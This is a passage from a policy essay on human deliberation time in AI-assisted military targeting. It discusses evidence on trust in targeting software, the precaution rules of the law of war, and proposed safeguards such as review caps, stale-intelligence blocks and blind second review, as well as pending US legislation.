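Some incentives work in the opposite direction. A commander who unlawfully attacks civilians may face prosecution, while no court will punish one for sparing a lawful target. Amoroso and colleagues argue that a state which knowingly relies on a system with an error rate of about 10%, as Israel reportedly did with Lavender, breaks the rules that protect civilians, and that individuals could be criminally responsible. Deterrence depends on the chance of punishment as well as its severity, so even a severe penalty may deter little if few offenders receive it.

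Many soldiers also distrust software. *Black Box Warfare* tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found them reluctant to follow a targeting system's advice, according to the abstract on Schneier on Security. Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same research, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. He reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a system, but that this difference disappeared once they received more details. The researchers found no automation bias. Simulations by the Australian Army Research Centre also suggested that people may give a decision-support system's data no weight.

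These results and the reports of hasty approvals in Gaza could both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. People in an experiment have no superior counting their approvals and no queue to clear. Soldiers who distrust a system may still approve its targets quickly if their unit rewards them for it.

Lushenko's survey gives the most detailed picture of what American officers want from AI. In October 2023 he showed each officer nine invented scenarios from a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology. He randomly varied nine features, including the technology's accuracy and purpose, the degree of human control and the number of civilian deaths, and asked the officers how much they trusted the technology. *Trust but Verify*, an earlier Modern War Institute account of what appears to be the same survey, reports that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings.

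On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 for systems that caused the most civilian deaths. Officers trusted systems more under American or international regulation. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is.

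Average trust was above the midpoint in nearly every condition, so the officers did not distrust the technology across the board, but their answers suggest that they do not want to hand over their decisions. Lushenko presents the results as relevant to strategic decisions, although the scenarios describe technology based on the ground, in the air or in space, not software advising a president. The officers were volunteers from two colleges, and a survey cannot reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

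Officers who supported requiring approval from Congress also trusted AI more, although the evidence for that link was weak. Lushenko suggests political approval may help shield commanders from blame. If so, a safeguard meant to make people more careful could also make them more willing to act.

Commanders often want to make the decision themselves. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. This professional pride is an obstacle to full automation, but a commander who insists on making every final decision can still spend only seconds on each.

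### Do institutions pay for judgement?

Goldfarb and Lindsay, in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), expect AI to make people more important in war. They explained the economics in an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). They define prediction as filling in missing information from the available data, and judgement as deciding which outcomes are worth having and what to give up for them. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, so an organisation makes more predictions and needs more judgement to decide what to do about each one, just as people buy more butter when bread becomes cheaper.

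In the blame formula, p is a prediction, and software may estimate it for 100 buildings in a minute. The other two terms are judgements of how bad a mistake would be. Somebody has to make those judgements for each building, because they depend on who lives nearby and what the war is for.

Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that some judgements can be made in advance. If a commander can say exactly what to do in every case, one decision can cover thousands of predictions, and the organisation can automate the task. They divide military work accordingly:

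| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well (logistics) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgements** | People and machines work together (intelligence and planning) | People do better (strategy and command) |

They expect most military operations to involve poor data and difficult judgements. They also think a clever enemy would respond to good predictions by changing the problem, for instance by corrupting the data or creating political division. A force that had replaced its experienced staff would struggle to notice the change. They therefore predict that armed forces will need better-educated people, including junior ones who understand both local politics and the software.

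The argument shows that judgement becomes more useful, but not that anyone will pay for it. In an armed force, the officer who decides how many reviewers to employ sees their salaries and the delay, but the people who gain most from careful judgement may be civilians in another country, or a government that avoids a crisis it never hears about.

Recent American spending supports that worry. In his strategy, Hegseth promises substantial investment in computing power for prediction and special pay to attract technical staff who can run the software. The Pentagon has meanwhile cut most of the staff who advised on civilian harm. A former adviser told ProPublica that their programme had a budget of $7 million. That is $3,500 for each of the 2,000 munitions in Stanley's declaration, far less than the price of a guided missile.

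But Central Command refilled some of its civilian-harm posts when the Iran campaign began, which suggests that at least one headquarters noticed the shortage. Goldfarb and Lindsay may be right about what armed forces need, even if commanders discover it only after a war has started, when targets are already arriving and it is difficult to train a specialist.

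## Rules and designs that protect time for deliberation

Armed forces often have little incentive to make careful checks, but the law of war requires some. The main rules for attackers are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified the treaty. However, the ICRC regards the treaty's core precautions as customary law, which binds every state, and the US military's manual also requires feasible precautions.

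### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that a target is civilian, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack.

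The article sets no minimum time. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so an air-defence crew with one minute is required to check less than a planning staff with a month. Software can supply part of the evidence, but the ICRC thinks that relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy the law. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, published an argument that the duty to verify also covers the software's accuracy and reliability. On that view, a force would have to test a tool before relying on it, which also takes time.

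### Does self-created urgency excuse a missed check?

Many military lawyers stress that commanders are legally judged by what they could reasonably have known when they decided. The classic precedent is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge, finding that he could honestly have believed the destruction was urgently necessary. On this view, haste can be a legitimate military consideration, because a surprise attack may save the lives of the attacker's own soldiers and every force has a limited number of analysts.

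Critics answer that an attacker cannot use a shortage of time it created as an excuse. Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) applies this to the strike on the Minab school. It argues that striking a fixed site without current, verified intelligence, in an area the attacker could observe, is a violation in its own right (passage reproduced in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited*, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also treats the use of outdated data as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds that asking whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow, because the software also changes the conditions in which people make legal judgements.

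In May 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav supply agency, and the databases that should have exposed the error did not have the embassy's new address. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia saw no basis for charging the aircrew or senior leaders, since other officials had given them wrong information. It also wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets.

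In 2004 an international claims commission held Eritrea liable for bombs that hit a school and its neighbourhood in the Ethiopian town of Mekele. The commission accepted that Eritrea had been aiming at the airport, but found that it had not taken all feasible precautions, partly because its crews had almost no experience with their equipment.

The Belgrade committee considered crimes by individuals, while the claims commission considered the liability of a state. Both results fit a middle position, in which a commander may escape punishment for failing to make a check that the pace of the campaign made impossible, but the state remains responsible for that pace.

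The critics have the better argument about targets planned in advance. Article 57 applies to the people who plan an attack as well as to whoever gives the final order, so the time available for checking includes the months of planning. If hurrying could make a check infeasible, the forces that hurried most would have the lightest duty to check. The military lawyers' reading is stronger for targets that appear during the fighting, and for the few sites where surprise matters on the first morning. No international court has ruled on a case in which software produced a target list too long to check.

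### Limits on targets per reviewer

A force could cap the number of targets that each reviewer may approve in a 12-hour shift, for instance at 48 if a proper review takes 15 minutes. When more nominations arrive, commanders have to add reviewers or let targets wait in a visible queue. Without the cap, reviewers could take less care over each target without commanders noticing.

Reviewing each target would require a modest number of staff. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 US and Israeli targets in 40 days of the Iran war, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). That is an average of 425 a day. Nine reviewers could handle that many if each target took 15 minutes, and 36 could if each took an hour. Each additional approval, such as a lawyer's, would require a similar number of people.

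The closest precedent comes from medicine. In 1987, American newspapers revealed that some laboratories paid staff by the slide to screen cervical smears and were missing cancers. Congress responded with a law in 1988, and federal rules now limit a screener to 100 slides a day over at least eight hours, an average of nearly five minutes per slide. The rule shows that a government can regulate the pace of expert checking, but not that a cap would make targeting more accurate.

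*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that US law set a minimum decision window for lethal attacks by autonomous systems. The group accepts that there is a serious case for military AI, because deciding faster than an opponent can be an advantage. However, under any minimum, reviewers can wait out the required time without examining the proposed attack, and they have a reason to do so if their superiors track the number of approvals.

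### Blocks on out-of-date intelligence

At Minab the software warned that the intelligence was old, but commanders went ahead. An automatic block would have been harder to ignore than a warning. The system would record when somebody last verified each target, and would not pass the coordinates to a weapon if that date was too long ago. In an emergency, a named commander could override the block by giving a signed, written reason. In the blame formula, the signature increases the commander's personal penalty for acting on a false target.

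If each verification expired after 30 days and took ten minutes to renew, keeping 5,500 targets current would take about 31 working hours a day, or three analysts on 12-hour shifts. A list ten times as long would need 26 analysts. The block would also have to require new evidence, such as a recent image, because a system that accepted a click alone would have recorded each fruitless review of the Minab building as a fresh verification.

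Hospitals have tested the difference between a warning and a block. Brian Strom and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in 2010, of a computer system that almost completely blocked clinicians from prescribing two dangerously interacting drugs together. Clinicians gave up the prescription 57% of the time, compared with 14% in a control group without the block. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A military block would probably also stop more mistakes than an alert does, but sometimes delay a strike that should have gone ahead.

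### Extra time for doubtful and irreversible cases

Staff could act on software's advice immediately when the step is easy to undo, such as moving a drone, and keep longer reviews for strikes. A Senate bill by Kirsten Gillibrand would require additional human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs, according to Just Security.

Some forces already set a non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher approval (Dorsey, 2025, *Proportionality under Pressure*). The cutoff leaves senior commanders more time to consider the strikes expected to kill the most civilians. Dorsey objects that it turns a legal and moral judgement into arithmetic, and that commanders may come to approve any strike below it.

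Sorting also depends on the file being accurate. An estimate based on the Minab file could have shown few or no civilians and put the strike on the faster route. Software that reports high confidence in a wrong answer would cause the same problem.

A random sample can reveal such errors. If staff fully checked 5% of 5,500 routine targets, they would examine 275. If 2% of the whole list were wrong, they would find five or six mistakes and could estimate that roughly a hundred more remained. The sample would probably miss any particular school on the list, but the mistakes it revealed would give commanders a reason to slow down.

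### A second reviewer who has not seen the machine's answer

A second reviewer should reach a conclusion before seeing the machine's recommendation or a colleague's approval. If two reviewers each miss 20% of wrong targets and make their mistakes independently, only 4% get past both. If the second reviewer sees the recommendation and the approval first, the mistakes are no longer independent and more wrong targets will get through. Dorsey warns of anchoring, in which people's later judgements shift towards the first figure they see, such as a casualty estimate.

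Traditional planning provided some of this protection by accident. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, points out that traditional planning involved many planners with different expertise, whose disagreements served as checks. A single program may consider the same factors, but its users can hardly see how it weighed them.

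In an experiment published in 2022 by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from AI. Those who had to record their own answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. This suggests that blind review, in which a reviewer judges a target before seeing the system's recommendation, may catch more bad targets but also reject more good ones. A wrong rejection does little harm when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, because a third person can settle the disagreement.

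Blind review roughly doubles the work, so a force might reserve it for strikes near homes and a random sample of the rest. The reviewers also need separate evidence, since two people looking at the same outdated picture will probably make the same mistake. The ICRC recommends designing systems so that users can check an output against another source of information.

### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

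Most targeting software searches for things to attack. Targeting experts have proposed a program that would instead automatically check each target against public maps for signs that it is a mistake. The program could also search no-strike lists and look for changes since the last review, such as a new playground.

Suppose that 55 of 5,500 targets (1%) are wrong, and that the program flags 44 of them along with 5% of the genuine targets, which adds 272. Analysts who spend an hour on each flagged target would need 316 hours, instead of 5,500 for the whole list. About one flag in seven would be right, which is high enough to keep people interested.

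An imperfect program is much safer in this role because a false flag causes an hour's delay, whereas a false nomination can kill people. But reviewers may check the targets it has passed less carefully, and in this example those targets include 11 mistakes. The program might also fail without warning in poor conditions. Just Security reports that in early tests, Maven correctly identified only 30% of tanks in snow.

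The evidence for this remedy comes mostly from reconstructing past errors, and a program searching thousands of buildings might do worse than a reporter who already knows which one to look for. Just Security suggests that officials evaluate targeting software by how well it identifies civilians and protected buildings, as well as by its technical accuracy. Officials could test this on old target lists whose errors are now known.

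### Taking nuclear missiles off alert

Governments can allow more time for a nuclear decision by making a fast launch impossible. Technicians can disable a missile by opening a switch in its silo or, for a longer delay, by removing the warhead. In the false-alarm model, this increases the time for checking from minutes to hours or days, so a 32-minute alarm like the one in June 1980 would end long before anyone could launch.

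In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took 450 Minuteman II missiles and all US bombers off alert. About a week later, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that his country would take some 500 missiles off alert. Both sides acted quickly without a treaty, but relations were unusually good and the American missiles were already due for retirement. Nobody can measure how much these steps reduced the risk of accidental war.

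The drawback is that an enemy could destroy disabled missiles in their silos. This matters less to a country with missile submarines at sea, such as the United States, whose submarines carry more than half of its deployed strategic warheads. A more serious objection is that if one side starts to reconnect its missiles during a crisis, the other may take this as preparation for an attack and hurry to reconnect its own. Slow and visible reconnection would reduce that danger, but inspectors would need access to some of the most secret sites in each country.

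A government could keep its missiles ready to launch but drop launch on warning from its plans. An opponent could not verify the change, but the government's leaders would gain time to deliberate whether or not the opponent believed them.

### Training people to slow down

Police officers, like air-defence crews, may have to decide within seconds whether someone is about to attack them. De-escalation training teaches officers to gain time where they can. An officer facing a man with a knife can step back behind a car to have more time to talk, call for help and notice that the man is ill.

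Robin Engel and colleagues tested one such course in Louisville, Kentucky, where the police trained their patrol divisions in a random order, so the researchers could compare divisions before and after training with others still waiting for it. Use-of-force incidents fell by about 28%, injuries to members of the public by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%. The drop in officer injuries is the most useful result for the military case, because the main argument against hesitating is that it gets one's own side killed.

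Oeindrila Dube, Sandy Jo MacArthur and Anuj Shah randomly assigned some of 2,070 Chicago police officers to training in looking for other explanations of what they saw. The trained officers used force less, made fewer discretionary arrests and were injured less often, while doing as much police work as before. This training addresses the problem on the Vincennes, whose crew interpreted new information to fit the attack they expected.

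The effects vary. A randomised trial in Tempe, Arizona, found no clear fall in how often trained officers used force, although members of the public suffered fewer injuries. Police can also often step back, which a ship's crew facing a missile cannot do. The military equivalent would add many false alarms to the exercises with simulated airliners that Fogarty recommended, so that crews practise using a spare 20 seconds for the most informative check.

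Training individuals does little to reduce urgency that their superiors have built into an operation. In March 2020, Louisville officers killed Breonna Taylor during a night-time raid on her home. A patrol officer's skill in slowing an encounter is of limited use in an operation designed to be sudden. Similarly, an analyst trained to question a target list still needs permission to delay a strike.

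### When delay loses targets and lives

All these remedies take time, and sometimes the delay kills people. A launcher that escapes during a review may fire on a city that evening. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, includes a broader objection from retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who doubts that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents would be useful against an opponent such as China, because the pace and scale would be so different.

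A rough rule shows where the objection holds. Another hour of checking is worthwhile if:

**chance of finding a mistake × harm avoided > chance of losing the target × value of hitting it**

Suppose that hitting the wrong building is ten times as bad as hitting the right one is good:

| Target | Chance of losing it during an hour's check | The check is worthwhile if it exposes a mistake in more than |
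|---|---|---|
| Fixed building, before the war starts | 0.1% | 1 target in 10,000 |
| Building whose occupants may leave | 20% | 1 in 50 |
| Launcher about to drive away | 90% | 1 in 11 |

The percentages are illustrative, but the differences between the rows are large enough to remain even if the percentages changed considerably. Few target lists are so accurate that an hour spent deliberating over a fixed building would be wasted. Commanders would need a particular reason for doubt to justify spending that long on a launcher.

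Delaying a strike on one building also need not slow the campaign, as long as the force has other targets that staff have already checked. Deptula's objection is therefore strongest for mobile targets in a large war, and much weaker for bridges, depots and headquarters in the same war.

A fixed minimum review time would be dangerous for a crew facing an incoming missile, because they could be killed before the review ended. The useful measures in that case are taken beforehand, such as loading the right identification codes, showing altitude on the main display and closing the airspace to airliners. A sensible rule would therefore leave crews free to defend themselves against an approaching threat, but require a full check before an attack when their own side chooses the timing.

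### Proposals for decision-support systems

The ICRC wants designers and commanders to preserve "sufficient time and space" for human deliberation and to make sure that users can understand and challenge a system's output. It is most cautious about tools that recommend actions or make predictions. Its advice covers design and operating procedures, but it leaves armed forces to decide how much time is sufficient.

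International rules have focused on autonomous weapons, which states have discussed since 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Those talks do not cover software that only advises a person. Blanchard and Bruun, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), consider three options defensible: states could add decision-support systems to the existing efforts, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. They recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed, draw on what they have learned about human oversight from the weapons talks, and fund research into the gaps.

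Adding decision-support software to the agenda of existing talks would avoid years of setting up a new forum, but could slow negotiations that already depend on consensus. A new process could address workload and review time directly, if enough states wanted it. The UN General Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI in December 2024, but it does not bind states and sets no minimum time for reviewing a target.

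CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's study, wants US forces to use more decision-support software. It recommends giving these systems access to individual units' data, copying the practice of having soldiers and software engineers develop tools together, and sending data and evaluation teams to the major commands. It also wants forces to use the tools in command centres during real operations, so that engineers learn from users. The evaluation teams could measure how long people spend on each decision and which errors they catch. But learning during real operations is safer with ammunition supply, one of CSET's two case studies, than with choosing targets.

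According to CNN, US law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but places no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI. On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives with no power over legislation, held a hearing on military AI. The witnesses included representatives of Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

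Congress had already begun to consider binding rules. Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and the Senate's version of the annual defence bill took up many of their ideas. According to Just Security's analysis, the Senate version would require commanders and operators to understand the context and be able to supervise, intervene in or terminate a system's use of force. It would also sort systems into two tiers by how much human judgement they need, train staff to question and override outputs, and record failures in a central repository.

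The House version would go further on decision support by having the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to software that recommends targets or helps to plan operations. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". In the same article, Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supported oversight but worried that officials would be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improved.

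Just Security found that none of these proposals addressed the pace of AI-enabled operations or specified how much time a reviewer needs. A military might satisfy much of the Senate's wording by giving an officer the power to stop a strike but only 20 seconds to consider it. The two tiers would be a natural place to add caps or minimum review times, though Just Security notes that the US military tends to resist limits on pace. Mark Kelly's bill would at least make forces keep records of targeting decisions. If the records showed when each reviewer opened and approved a file, investigators could establish how long the reviews took.

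On 8 December 2026 the House Armed Services Committee released a version of the defence bill that *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) describes as final. *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (Aviation Week, 2026) reported that the House and Senate had each released a version that day and still had differences to settle. The bill was not yet law.
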